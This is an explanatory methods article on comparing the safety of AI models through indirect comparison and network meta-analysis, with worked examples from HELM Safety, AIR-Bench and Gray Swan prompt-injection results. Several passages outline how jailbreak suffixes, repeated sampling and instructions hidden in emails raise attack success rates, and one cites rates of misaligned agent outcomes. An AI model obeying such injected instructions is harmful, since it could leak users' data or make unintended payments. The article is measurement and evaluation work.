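# Comparing the safety of AI models that were never tested on the same scenarios

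## Why safety results are hard to compare, and what an indirect comparison does

In an AI safety evaluation, a model responds to a set of prompts or simulated situations, and a person or a program decides whether each response was safe. The results are hard to compare because different models have often been given different tests. Medical researchers have the same problem with drugs that no trial has compared directly. They use indirect comparison, which estimates the difference between two drugs from trials that compared each of them with the same third drug, and network meta-analysis, which does this for a whole set of drugs at once. Both methods could in principle work on AI models.

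The tables behind the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a report card on AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, illustrate the problem. In November 2025 the institute collected scores from two tests run by Stanford University. HELM Safety combines five older tests into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Six developers had a score, from 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5 down to 0.84 for xAI's Grok-4, but the institute found none for GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, or for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. AIR-Bench consists of 5,694 requests that a model ought to refuse. The institute found AIR-Bench scores for all eight developers, but Z.ai's 0.55 was for a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, and Alibaba's 0.79 was for Qwen3 235B. Neither table shows whether GLM-4.6 was safer than Grok-4.

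Part of this gap came from the choice of model. A HELM Safety chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, includes Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. By the time of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Z.ai and Alibaba had scores on both tests for their newest models, while Meta's new model, Muse Spark, had none on either.

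Filling the gap did not settle how the models rank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 ranked first of eight models on AIR-Bench (0.94) but sixth of eight on HELM Safety (0.81). Its lowest HELM Safety score was 0.46 on XSTest, which takes points off for refusing harmless requests. AIR-Bench has no harmless requests, so a model loses no points there for refusing too much. That probably explains some of the difference in rank, though GLM 5.1 also did poorly on HELM Safety's plainly dangerous prompts.

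Developers' own reports are little help in comparing the safety of models. Nearly all developers publish results on the same few capability tests, such as mathematics and coding, but when Stanford HAI tabulated the results reported for seven models on safety and related tests, most of the cells were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the tests.

### What a safety result consists of

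A safety score such as 0.81 is the result of a procedure, and a change at any step can change the score. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for the first version of its test suite. The suite uses five scenario sets, which are collections of prompts, tasks or simulated situations (public ones are often called benchmarks). Among them, SimpleSafetyTests has 100 obviously dangerous requests, HarmBench has 321 unsafe prompts, and BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, has 58,492 questions. A grader then decides whether each response was safe. For BBQ, a program checks the answer against a key. For the other four sets, two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each mark the response, and their marks are averaged. Finally, the evaluator, here the Stanford team, averages the scores from the five sets, so the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests count as much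 as the 58,492 questions in BBQ.

Even within one table, the averages can be calculated differently for different models. In the Summer 2026 figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3 both average 0.87. Grok's average includes all five of its scores. Gemini's includes only four, leaving out a 0.00 on BBQ that looks more like a failed run than a finding about bias. Including the zero would lower Gemini's average to 0.70.

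Results also depend on the test settings, including the standing instructions the model receives, how much randomness goes into its answers, whether a separate filter screens them, and how many attempts the tester makes. The number of attempts strongly affects the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which the grader found unsafe compliance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a prompt with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They also tested 160 prompts from an earlier study, which had reported a 31% success rate against Llama 2 7B with one attempt per prompt. With 50 attempts per prompt, a high randomness setting and no special attack technique, the rate was 83%. The two studies used different graders, but a difference that large comes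 mostly from the extra attempts and the randomness.

A study, in what follows, means one evaluator running one scenario set with one grader on two or more models under stated settings.

The word "provider" is confusing because people use it for three different parties. The developer built the model. The host runs it for customers, as Amazon's Bedrock service does with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The evaluator ran the test, and may be the developer itself. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their leading models (the numbers that make up the trained model), so anyone with enough hardware can host them, and a host may run a compressed version. The "FP8" after some model names in the AIR-Bench table marks a version compressed by storing each weight in eight bits. One company can hold several roles. OpenAI's GPT-4o was both one of the 24 models that Kaiyom and colleagues tested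 and one of their two graders.

### Log odds

Comparing models across tests means adding and subtracting differences, and percentages are a poor scale for that. The usual substitute is the log odds. If p is the attack success rate, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log odds are their natural logarithm. A model that complies with 20% of harmful requests has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one unsafe response for every four safe ones, and log odds of ln 0.25 = −1.39. A rate of 50% has log odds of 0. Counting safe responses instead of unsafe ones changes only the sign of the log odds.

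The log-odds scale stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where many safety scores now lie. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and Stanford HAI suggests that the test may be too coarse to tell them apart. But if the scores are roughly shares of safe responses, a model at 0.90 fails five times as often as a model at 0.98. Their log odds differ by 1.69, whereas the log odds of 0.50 and 0.58 differ by only 0.32.

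### Raw and anchored comparison

If one evaluator has tested model B and another has tested model C on something else, comparing the two raw scores can mislead. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench twice, first with the plain prompts and then with prompts to which an automated attack had added strings of gibberish that tend to break a model's safeguards. The attack lowered scores by 25.9% on average. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 on the plain prompts and 0.625 on the attacked ones, far ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.633 and 0.281. If one evaluator had published only GPT-3.5 Turbo's plain score and another only Haiku's attacked score, readers would have seen 0.633 against 0.625 and might have concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly safer.

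The alternative is to first compare B and C with a common comparator, a model that was given both tests. The attack success rates below are invented, with log odds in brackets.

| Model | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% (−1.39) | 50% (0.00) |
| B | 10% (−2.20) | not run |
| C | not run | 25% (−1.10) |

The same model, A, scored 20% on the first test and 50% on the second, so the second test is a good deal harder. B scored 10% on the easier test, and C scored 25% on the harder one. In log-odds, B is 0.81 lower than A on the easier test (−2.20 minus −1.39), and C is 1.10 lower than A on the harder one. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives B minus C as −0.81 + 1.10 = 0.29. Higher means less safe here, so C comes out somewhat safer than B, even though B's raw score is much lower. The estimate implies that C would have scored about 8% on the easier test, against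 B's 10%, and that B would have scored about 31% on the harder test, against C's 25%.

An indirect comparison works if each model's log odds on a test are the sum of a number for the model and a number for the test. Subtracting A's log odds from B's on the same test then removes the test's number and leaves B minus A. Doing the same for C and A on the other test leaves C minus A. Subtracting one of these differences from the other removes A and leaves the difference between B and C.

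Using percentage points would have given an impossible result. B beats A by 10 points and C beats A by 25, so C should beat B by 15, which would make C's rate on the easier test −5%. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, Welton and colleagues, 2024) specifies that differences must add up "on an appropriate scale", and for rates log odds are the common choice.

The cancellation fails if the harder test is not harder by the same amount for every model. Suppose the test relies on a trick to which A is unusually prone, and that without this weakness A would have scored 35% instead of 50%. C's advantage over A then shrinks from 1.10 to 0.48 and B minus C becomes −0.33, which makes B the safer model even though nothing about B or C has changed. The trick is an effect modifier, a feature of a study that changes the difference between models and not just the overall level of their scores.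 An anchored comparison corrects for a test's general difficulty but not for effect modifiers. It is also less precise than a direct test of the same size because it includes the sampling errors of both studies.

### Where the method comes from

In medicine the anchor is usually a placebo or a standard treatment. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane organisation's handbook for reviewers, uses dietary advice as its example. Some trials compare advice from a dietitian with advice from a doctor, and others compare a dietitian with a nurse, so doctor and nurse can be compared through the dietitian. Under the chapter's guidance, reviewers should not pool all the doctor groups and compare them with all the nurse groups pooled together. Each trial assigned its own patients at random, which makes the groups within it alike, and pooling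 loses that benefit. An AI study gets the same benefit more easily by giving every model identical prompts. Nothing in either field makes separate studies alike.

*The development of network meta-analysis* (Lee, 2022) traces indirect comparison to statistical techniques that Eddy and colleagues published in 1989 and 1990. They explained it with test scores: if we know the gap between Tom and George and the gap between George and Bill, we can calculate the gap between Tom and Bill. In 1996 Higgins and Whitehead combined trials of two treatments for preventing bleeding in patients with cirrhosis. Some trials compared the treatments with each other, and others compared one of them with a control. Higgins and Whitehead wanted to make a single comparison more precise by using evidence from the others, but their model works for any number of treatments, and according to Ades and colleagues, it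 is still the one analysts use most.

Bucher and colleagues set out the simple three-way subtraction a year later, in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997). They tried it on two drug treatments that prevent a type of pneumonia in people with HIV, which direct trials had also compared. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one treatment. The direct trials favoured the same treatment by much less, with a risk ratio of 0.64. The two ratios measure slightly different things, and chance could account for the disagreement (p = 0.11), but this first test gave the method weak support, and the paper advised researchers to seek direct comparisons wherever they could.

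Lumley introduced the term "network meta-analysis" in 2002, with a model that allowed for disagreement between direct and indirect evidence but could handle only trials with two groups. Lu and Ades (2004), in *Mixed treatment comparisons*, extended the approach to trials with more groups. This matters for AI because an evaluator typically runs many models at once. Lee cites a search that found seven published reviews using the method up to July 2007, and estimates that 180 to 200 new ones appeared in 2018. The method still has critics. When Britain's health guidance body relied on it for draft guidelines on depression, 23 Members of Parliament signed a motion calling it "a flawed methodology".

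### What has to be true

When both models and the scenario set are public, someone should run the missing test, which is far easier than organising a drug trial. In other cases this may be impossible, because developers withdraw old models and do much of their safety testing internally, on scenarios that outsiders cannot run on a rival's model.

When nobody has tested two models on the same scenarios, an indirect comparison of them depends on assumptions that medical statisticians usually group as homogeneity, transitivity and consistency. Homogeneity means that the true difference between the same two models is either the same in every study or varies around a typical value. This variation is called heterogeneity. Transitivity means that the linked studies do not differ systematically in their effect modifiers. Consistency means that the true direct and indirect differences for the same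 pair agree. Statisticians still disagree about how far these assumptions are separate, and all three were formulated for studies of drugs in patients. Whether existing AI safety results can show which model is safer, and by how much, depends on whether they satisfy these assumptions, which has to be checked against evidence.

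## Defining what is compared and laying out the network

Before subtracting any results, an analyst has to choose the quantity to compare and decide what counts as one model. Only then can the analyst see which results connect to each other.

### The quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers calculate "attack success rate" in several incompatible ways. They propose that evaluators first write down a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as unsafe. The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts are supposed to represent. The conditions cover everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge. The true attack success rate is the probability that a request drawn from the goal distribution gets an unsafe response under those conditions. A published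 rate only estimates this probability, because the evaluator tests a finite list of prompts and the grader makes mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues require that the true quantities be comparable before anyone compares the estimates. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate would be a poor way to judge the new drug, and enrolling more patients would not help.

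Developers' own tests often fail this requirement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model, counts a response as harmful if it facilitates the requested harm. This grading is deliberately strict, and it flagged many responses like one in which the model refused to name a drug dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead counts responses that break OpenAI's own policies. Anthropic's prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, while OpenAI built its main set around conversations that its existing models were still handling badly. A score of 95% would therefore mean different things on the two tests.

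The prompts need not be identical. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing a system for toxic speech in Canada, where the English and French prompts have to differ but can share one definition of toxic speech. An indirect comparison of models B and C can likewise use different scenario sets, as long as both sets approximate the same stated threat model. The quantity to estimate is the log odds of B minus the log odds of C under that threat model.

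### One attempt or many

The number of attempts is the condition that most often differs. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared two ways of breaking the safeguards of Llama 2 13B. The established method adds a string of gibberish to the prompt and refines the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues took one response to the final version, and the attack succeeded for 31% of prompts. Their own method doesn't change the prompt. It collects eight responses at each of 49 settings for randomness and related options, 392 in all, and a scoring model picks the one that looks most harmful. This method succeeded for 89% of prompts.

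The second method had a large advantage simply because it got 392 attempts. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in that many attempts (1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98). A fairer test would also have given the gibberish method 392 attempts, using strings it had produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a version of the experiment with 49 responses per prompt at every setting. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 rose with randomness. Extra randomness made many prompts less likely to work, but it raised others from practically no chance of working to a small chance, which is enough when there are 49 attempts.

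This is also why nobody can convert a one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate from the average alone. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of harmful requests on the first attempt. With the first model, every request has a 20% chance of working on each attempt, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds for 89% of requests. With the second, a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, so the ten-attempt rate is still 20%. A published one-attempt rate of 20% is therefore compatible with any ten-attempt rate from 20% to 89%.

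A rate can be converted to a different number of attempts if the evaluator kept the results for each prompt. If a prompt produced c unsafe responses in n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one unsafe response is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if 2 of 50 attempts produced unsafe responses, 10 attempts picked from the 50 have a 36% chance of including at least one. Averaging this chance over all prompts gives the rate for k attempts. If k is larger than n, the estimate requires a guess about the prompts that produced no unsafe responses.

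Correcting other mismatches requires different records. With saved responses, an analyst can apply a new success criterion. With results by category, the analyst can change the mix of requests, provided the test covered every category. The analyst cannot recover results for a setting that the evaluator never ran. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that even the possible corrections are often infeasible in practice because the logs are not detailed enough, and that many papers do not make clear how they calculated the rate.

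A common comparator sometimes cancels the effect of extra attempts, as it cancels a test's general difficulty. If attacks rarely succeed on any prompt, allowing k attempts multiplies each model's odds by roughly k, so the log-odds difference between models hardly changes. Anthropic's card includes a test by the security company Gray Swan of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15, and against Claude Opus 5 it was 0.4% and 4.8%. The log-odds difference is about 1.4 for one attempt and 1.6 for 15, and rounding could explain the change.

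Another test in the same card gave a different result. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Without Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5 with thinking on, a log-odds gap of 1.31. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in 27 against Opus 5, which reduces the gap to 0.51. If one study reports success per attempt and another reports success per scenario, subtracting their gaps gives the wrong answer even with a perfect common comparator.

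### What counts as one model

In a network diagram, each alternative is a dot, called a node, and a line joins two nodes if some study compared them directly. For AI models, each node is a particular version of a model with a particular system prompt (its standing instructions), set of external safeguards and level of reasoning effort, because a product name is too broad.

The system prompt alone can change which of two models scores as safer. Without one, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of Anthropic's harmful test requests, against 96.34% for Opus 5. On the claude.ai website, where the models run with a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 99.53% against 98.54%. Both differences are larger than the margins of error. In OpenAI's tests of agents in workplace software, the gap between two models shrank when OpenAI gave the agents a policy on when to ask the user for approval.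 GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%.

External safeguards can change which model answers. When certain classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. This happened in 23% of the runs in Gray Swan's 15-attempt test. The substitution seems to have made little difference there, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered. But for the earlier Fable 5, the share was 60%, so a node labeled "Fable 5" would mostly represent Opus 4.8.

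Evaluators of general capability have handled the same problem in different ways. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers in a single score. Vals AI published two scores, one with the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

Reasoning effort has a less predictable effect. In the Shade test, turning thinking off raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 3.61%, but lowered it against Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.3% to 0.15%. Labels can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking because a default setting had changed. A model's version can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI cautions that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at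 launch.

Medical reviewers often have to decide whether to merge such variants into one node or split them, for example when the variants are doses of a drug. Chaimani and colleagues advise setting criteria in advance, so that variants within a node are as similar as possible and the nodes are as different as possible. They cite a review of electronic aids for quitting smoking. The reviewers asked whether the advice was generic or tailored and whether it came through one channel or several, and sorted the aids into five categories.

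If one study ran Opus 5 with thinking and another ran it without, splitting the two settings into separate nodes may remove the only link between the studies. Merging them keeps the link but assumes that the setting makes no difference. A reasonable rule is to split when a study that ran both variants found a change in the order of the models or a large change in the gap between them, and to merge otherwise, then repeat the analysis with the opposite choice as a check. Under this rule, results with and without the claude.ai system prompt belong in separate nodes. The case for splitting Opus 5 by thinking is weaker, since the two settings differ by only 0.31 in log odds on the Shade test.

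The analyst can record a setting as a feature of the study if it was the same for every model in that study, but has to make it part of the node if it differed between models. Otherwise, the analyst will attribute the setting's effect to the model.

The network can also include models that nobody would choose today. Medical reviewers often include a placebo because so many trials used one, and an old model that many evaluators tested can connect the network in the same way. Chaimani and colleagues add that a broader network makes it harder to keep the studies similar, so evaluators should include an old model only for the connections it adds.

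### Drawing the network

A study covers only one scenario set and one grader, so a system card usually contains several studies, and the same study can appear in several cards. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published results from Gray Swan's prompt injection test, one with 1,804 attacks and the other with 1,810. An analyst who entered a model's results from both cards as independent evidence could be counting the same responses twice.

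Studies with many models need similar care. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, several AI developers and two government institutes, ran a public prompt injection competition. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that it involved 13 models, 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, but only 12 of the differences are independent, because the other 66 can be found by subtraction once the differences between one model and each of the others are known. Entering all 78 as separate studies would use each model's results 12 times and make the estimates look far too precise. The study should instead be entered as a single block, which Lu and Ades's method allows.

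The test that Gray Swan built from its competitions is a separate study. Participants often tailored their attacks to a particular model, so the targeted models tend to do worse on the test than models the participants never saw. Anthropic's card omits the targeted models for this reason. Gray Swan also did not run Qwen 3.8 on the scenarios where an agent operates a computer screen. Those scenarios were the hardest for Fable 5.1, with a 4.1% attack success rate over 15 attempts, against 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Qwen's average in the chart therefore covers a different test, and the analyst should either drop the screen scenarios for every model or treat each type of scenario as its own study.

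A report on only one model adds no comparison. Its single result depends on two unknowns, the model's safety and the test's difficulty, so any safety value can fit the result if the difficulty is adjusted to match. If the report includes a second model on the same test, we can estimate the difference in safety between the two.

Two models can be compared if a path of lines, however long, connects them. In Chaimani and colleagues' dietary-advice example, doctors and pharmacists can be compared through dietitians and nurses. If no path connects two models, the network is split into separate parts.

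Developers' in-house tests tend to produce separate groups of models that no study connects. The harmful-request results in Anthropic's card cover only five Claude models, and OpenAI's in-house tests compare Astra only with earlier OpenAI models. The estimated differences within each group may be precise, but an analyst could add any number to the log odds of every OpenAI model, subtract it from the difficulty of every OpenAI test, and fit the results exactly as well. More testing within the two groups would not fix this. Comparing them requires a study that connects them or further assumptions.

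One developer's results can also become hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in its new cards, and it has retired an in-house prompt injection test called Connectors because recent models do too well on it. A grid that VentureBeat compiled in 2026 lists an internal connectors test as OpenAI's evidence for GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 4.8, it lists two tests involving Gray Swan, plus an internal browser test with 129 environments.

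A shared test name does not guarantee a link between two models. A November 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute lists the tests that eight developers ran on their own models. Only four developers named any tests for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI and Google both used ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, but OpenAI made the questions open-ended while Google kept them multiple-choice. Anthropic and xAI both used the Virology Capabilities Test, but xAI used a text-only version. The analyst should enter such variants as different scenario sets. Other tests in the table could provide links. Google and xAI both used the biology and chemistry questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and Anthropic and Google both used parts of LAB-Bench, a test of biological research skills. But because each developer tested its own model, linking their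 results requires assuming that they used the same questions and settings.

### What to extract from each report

Before drawing any lines, the analyst should fill in the same sheet for every study, recording raw counts as well as percentages. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. The sheet should also include the date of the report's latest revision. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

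The example below is for Gray Swan's prompt injection test in Anthropic's card.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | System card for Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
| Developer and evaluator | Anthropic; Gray Swan |
| Success criterion | Agent follows a hidden instruction to do serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment |
| Grader | Not named in the description of the test |
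| Scenario set | 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from the 2026 competitions |
| Selection of attacks | Duplicates removed; attacks that worked across many models kept |
| Models | Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen 3.8 and others; none that the competitions targeted |
| Version | Final snapshot of Fable 5.1 |
| System prompt | Not given |
| External safeguards | Claude models: standard classifiers on, with Opus 4.8 as substitute; injection detectors off. Other developers' models: whatever their public services include |
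| Reasoning effort | Extended thinking for all models |
| Attempts | At least one success in 1, 10 or 15 |
| Results | Fable 5.1: 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0%. Opus 5: 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash: 9.2% for 15 attempts |
| Counts | Fable 5.1: 5 successes in 7,124 runs |
| Missing results | Qwen 3.8 on screen scenarios |

The row for counts shows how little evidence supports Fable 5.1's low rate. Five successes in 7,124 runs give a 95% interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.16% if every run was independent. Many runs shared a scenario, so the real uncertainty is larger. The row for safeguards shows that the Claude models and the competing models had different protections, which may explain part of the gap between them.

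The sheet also helps when comparing Astra with Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI reports a rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts for Astra, and Fable 5.1's rate is 1.0%. The evaluator and the number of attempts match, and the sets of attacks are nearly the same size, so this comparison is much more reliable than most comparisons between system cards. But OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its own safeguards on, and an analyst would still have to find out whether participants in the competitions had targeted an OpenAI model closely related to Astra.

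## Calculating an indirect comparison and checking it against a known answer

Once every study has a completed sheet, the calculation takes a few lines. Most analysts start from the formula that Bucher and colleagues set out in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis*. Let d(BA) be model B's log odds minus model A's in a study that tested both, and let d(CA) be C's log odds minus A's in another study. The indirect difference between B and C is

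d(BC) = d(BA) − d(CA)

The variance measures how much the estimate would move if the evaluators drew fresh prompts:

V(BC) = V(BA) + V(CA)

Although we subtract one difference from the other, we add their variances, because chance error in either study affects the answer. Chaimani and colleagues give the 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that sum.

If the results are counts, the variance of one model's log odds is roughly 1/(unsafe responses) + 1/(safe responses), and the variance of the difference between two models is the sum of their variances. In the invented example with models A, B and C, suppose each test had 400 prompts. V(BA) is then 0.0434 and V(CA) is 0.0233, so the variance of the indirect estimate is 0.0667. The interval around the estimate of 0.29 runs from −0.22 to 0.79. Because it includes zero, two tests of that size are not enough to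 show whether B or C is safer.

An indirect comparison needs more data than a direct one to reach the same precision. In *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, Thorlund and Mills (2012) explain that matching one head-to-head trial takes four trials of the same size, two on each side of the common comparator. When the two sides have different numbers of patients, n₁ and n₂, they give the effective sample size as n₁n₂/(n₁+n₂). With 1,000 patients on one side and 10,000 on the other, the indirect comparison is about as precise as a direct one with 909 patients, and enlarging the bigger side would add almost no precision. Thorlund and Mills warn that sample size is a poor guide to precision if the event rates differ much, and in AI safety they often do.

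Models tend to fail on the same prompts, so when a study gives every model the same set, some of the random variation from the choice of prompts cancels in the comparison. V(BA) is therefore usually smaller than the sum of the variances for two separate groups of prompts. An analyst needs results for each prompt to calculate how much smaller. Without them, the sum is a cautious estimate, as long as the prompts are independent of each other.

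### From three models to a network

With more than three models, it is easier to fit every result at once. For model m in study s, the additive network model is

logit(p) = study level + model effect

where logit(p) is another name for the log odds. This is the sum of a test number and a model number on which the three-way subtraction relies. The model effect is the same in every study, unless the analyst adds a term for variation between studies. Only differences between models matter, so the analyst picks one model as the reference and sets its effect to zero.

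*Network Meta-analysis on Disconnected Evidence Networks When Only Aggregate Data Are Available* writes out this model for drug trials. Each group's count of events follows a binomial distribution, and the study levels are "nuisance parameters", which are needed to fit the model but aren't of interest themselves. Many medical analysts instead model differences from a baseline treatment. Piepho, Williams and Madden compare the two approaches in *The Use of Two-Way Linear Mixed Models in Multitreatment Meta-Analysis*. For AI results, it is more natural to model each group's own result, with one row per AI model and study, because evaluators publish their tables that way.

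Bucher's formula is the smallest case. It covers three AI models and two studies, which give four results and four unknowns (two model effects and two study levels). The statistical model therefore always fits perfectly, so an analyst cannot use the data to test its assumption. Larger networks have more results than unknowns, and an analyst can use the extra results to check the fit.

Some of the simplest methods can't handle studies of more than two models. Chaimani and colleagues note that ordinary meta-regression is one of these. The R package netmeta can handle such studies. Balduzzi, Rücker and colleagues (2023), in *netmeta*, explain that a study of p treatments (here, AI models) enters as all p(p−1)/2 pairwise differences, with adjusted standard errors that stop the study from counting too heavily. The package uses the mathematics of electrical networks, treating variances like resistances.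 They add up along a path, and extra paths between two models lower the total. Packages such as gemtc and multinma fit Bayesian versions. For raw counts, any statistics program can fit the basic statistical model as an ordinary logistic regression with one indicator per study and one per AI model.

### Hiding the answer and estimating it

A simple way to test the formula is to take two models with known results on the same two tests, hide one result for each, and see whether the indirect estimate matches the known difference. The Future of Life Institute's tables from 3 November 2025 contain the results needed. The scores are more than a year old and the developers have since replaced the models, so this is only an exercise. Higher scores indicate safer behaviour, and the log odds are in brackets.

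| Model | HarmBench | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 (3.89) | 0.93 (2.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 (2.44) | 0.90 (2.20) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 (0.66) | 0.71 (0.90) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 (0.62) | 0.74 (1.05) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 (−0.12) | 0.48 (−0.08) |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 (−0.41) | 0.40 (−0.41) |

GPT-5 scored higher than Claude on both tests. The direct difference in log odds, GPT-5 minus Claude, is +1.45 on HarmBench and +0.39 on AIR-Bench.

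Suppose we had only Claude's HarmBench score and GPT-5's AIR-Bench score. Gemini took both tests, so it can serve as the common comparator. GPT-5 is 1.54 above Gemini on AIR-Bench, and Claude is 1.82 above Gemini on HarmBench. Subtracting Claude's lead from GPT-5's gives −0.28, so Claude ranks as safer. Using Grok as the comparator instead gives +0.14, which ranks GPT-5 as slightly safer.

If we hide the opposite two scores, so that GPT-5 has only a HarmBench score and Claude has only an AIR-Bench score, the indirect comparison through Gemini gives +2.12. The next table shows the results for all four possible comparators, with approximate 95% intervals. The last row comes from fitting the additive model to all the visible scores.

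| Comparator | GPT-5 on AIR-Bench, Claude on HarmBench | GPT-5 on HarmBench, Claude on AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.28 (−0.71 to 0.15) | 2.12 (1.38 to 2.86) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.09 (−0.52 to 0.34) | 1.93 (1.19 to 2.66) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.10 (−0.32 to 0.53) | 1.73 (1.00 to 2.47) |
| Grok 4 | 0.14 (−0.28 to 0.57) | 1.69 (0.96 to 2.43) |
| All four | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.37) | 1.86 (1.15 to 2.58) |

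An analyst with the first set of scores would call the two models equal, while an analyst with the second would conclude that GPT-5's odds of a safe response were more than six times Claude's. The models and tests are the same in both cases, and the only difference is which model took which test. The direct intervals are 0.66 to 2.24 on HarmBench and 0.26 to 0.52 on AIR-Bench, so the first analyst would be wrong about both tests and the second would be badly wrong about AIR-Bench.

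The formula's estimate of the AIR-Bench difference is off by 0.67 because it assumes that Claude's lead over Gemini is the same on both tests. The lead is 1.82 on HarmBench but only 1.15 on AIR-Bench. Gemini scored higher on AIR-Bench than on HarmBench, which suggests that AIR-Bench is easier, but GPT-5 and Claude both scored lower on it, so the correction for difficulty goes in the wrong direction. Using Grok as the anchor makes no correction, because Grok scored 0.40 on both tests, and the resulting +0.14 is just the raw gap between 0.93 and 0.92. Here the naive comparison was closer to both direct results than the one anchored through Gemini, probably because the two scenario sets differ in effect modifiers.

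With Gemini alone, the first analyst would have had no warning. Using all four comparators gives four estimates of how much easier AIR-Bench is, three more than needed, and they range from 0.43 in log odds with Gemini to zero with Grok. Q, the overall test of fit that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, is about 10.0 here, and chance would produce a value that large about 2% of the time. That should have made the analyst suspicious of the estimate, though it would not have revealed the right answer. One pair of models on one pair of tests is a very small trial of the method, and a fair trial would withhold many results across a larger network.

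### How far to trust the intervals

The intervals rest on several approximations. The HarmBench variances assume 400 prompts, the number Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* lists for the next release of HELM Safety, v1.17.0. Kaiyom and colleagues listed 321 for the first version, and using that number would widen HarmBench's contribution to the intervals by about 12%. The AIR-Bench variances treat the 5,694 prompts in *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) as independent, although many are rewordings of the same request. This has little effect on the first comparison through Gemini, because HarmBench contributes 93% of the variance. Tripling the AIR-Bench variance would only widen the interval from (−0.71 to 0.15) to (−0.75 to 0.18).

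The scores are also averages of graded marks, not proportions. AIR-Bench's judge can give half marks, so a score of 0.92 could mean that 8% of responses were completely unsafe or that 16% were half unsafe. The calculation treats the log odds of this average as the log odds of an event, which is convenient but not strictly correct. This probably makes the intervals too wide, because marks between 0 and 1 can't vary more than pass/fail marks with the same average. A more careful analysis would use the individual marks and set a threshold for what counts as unsafe.

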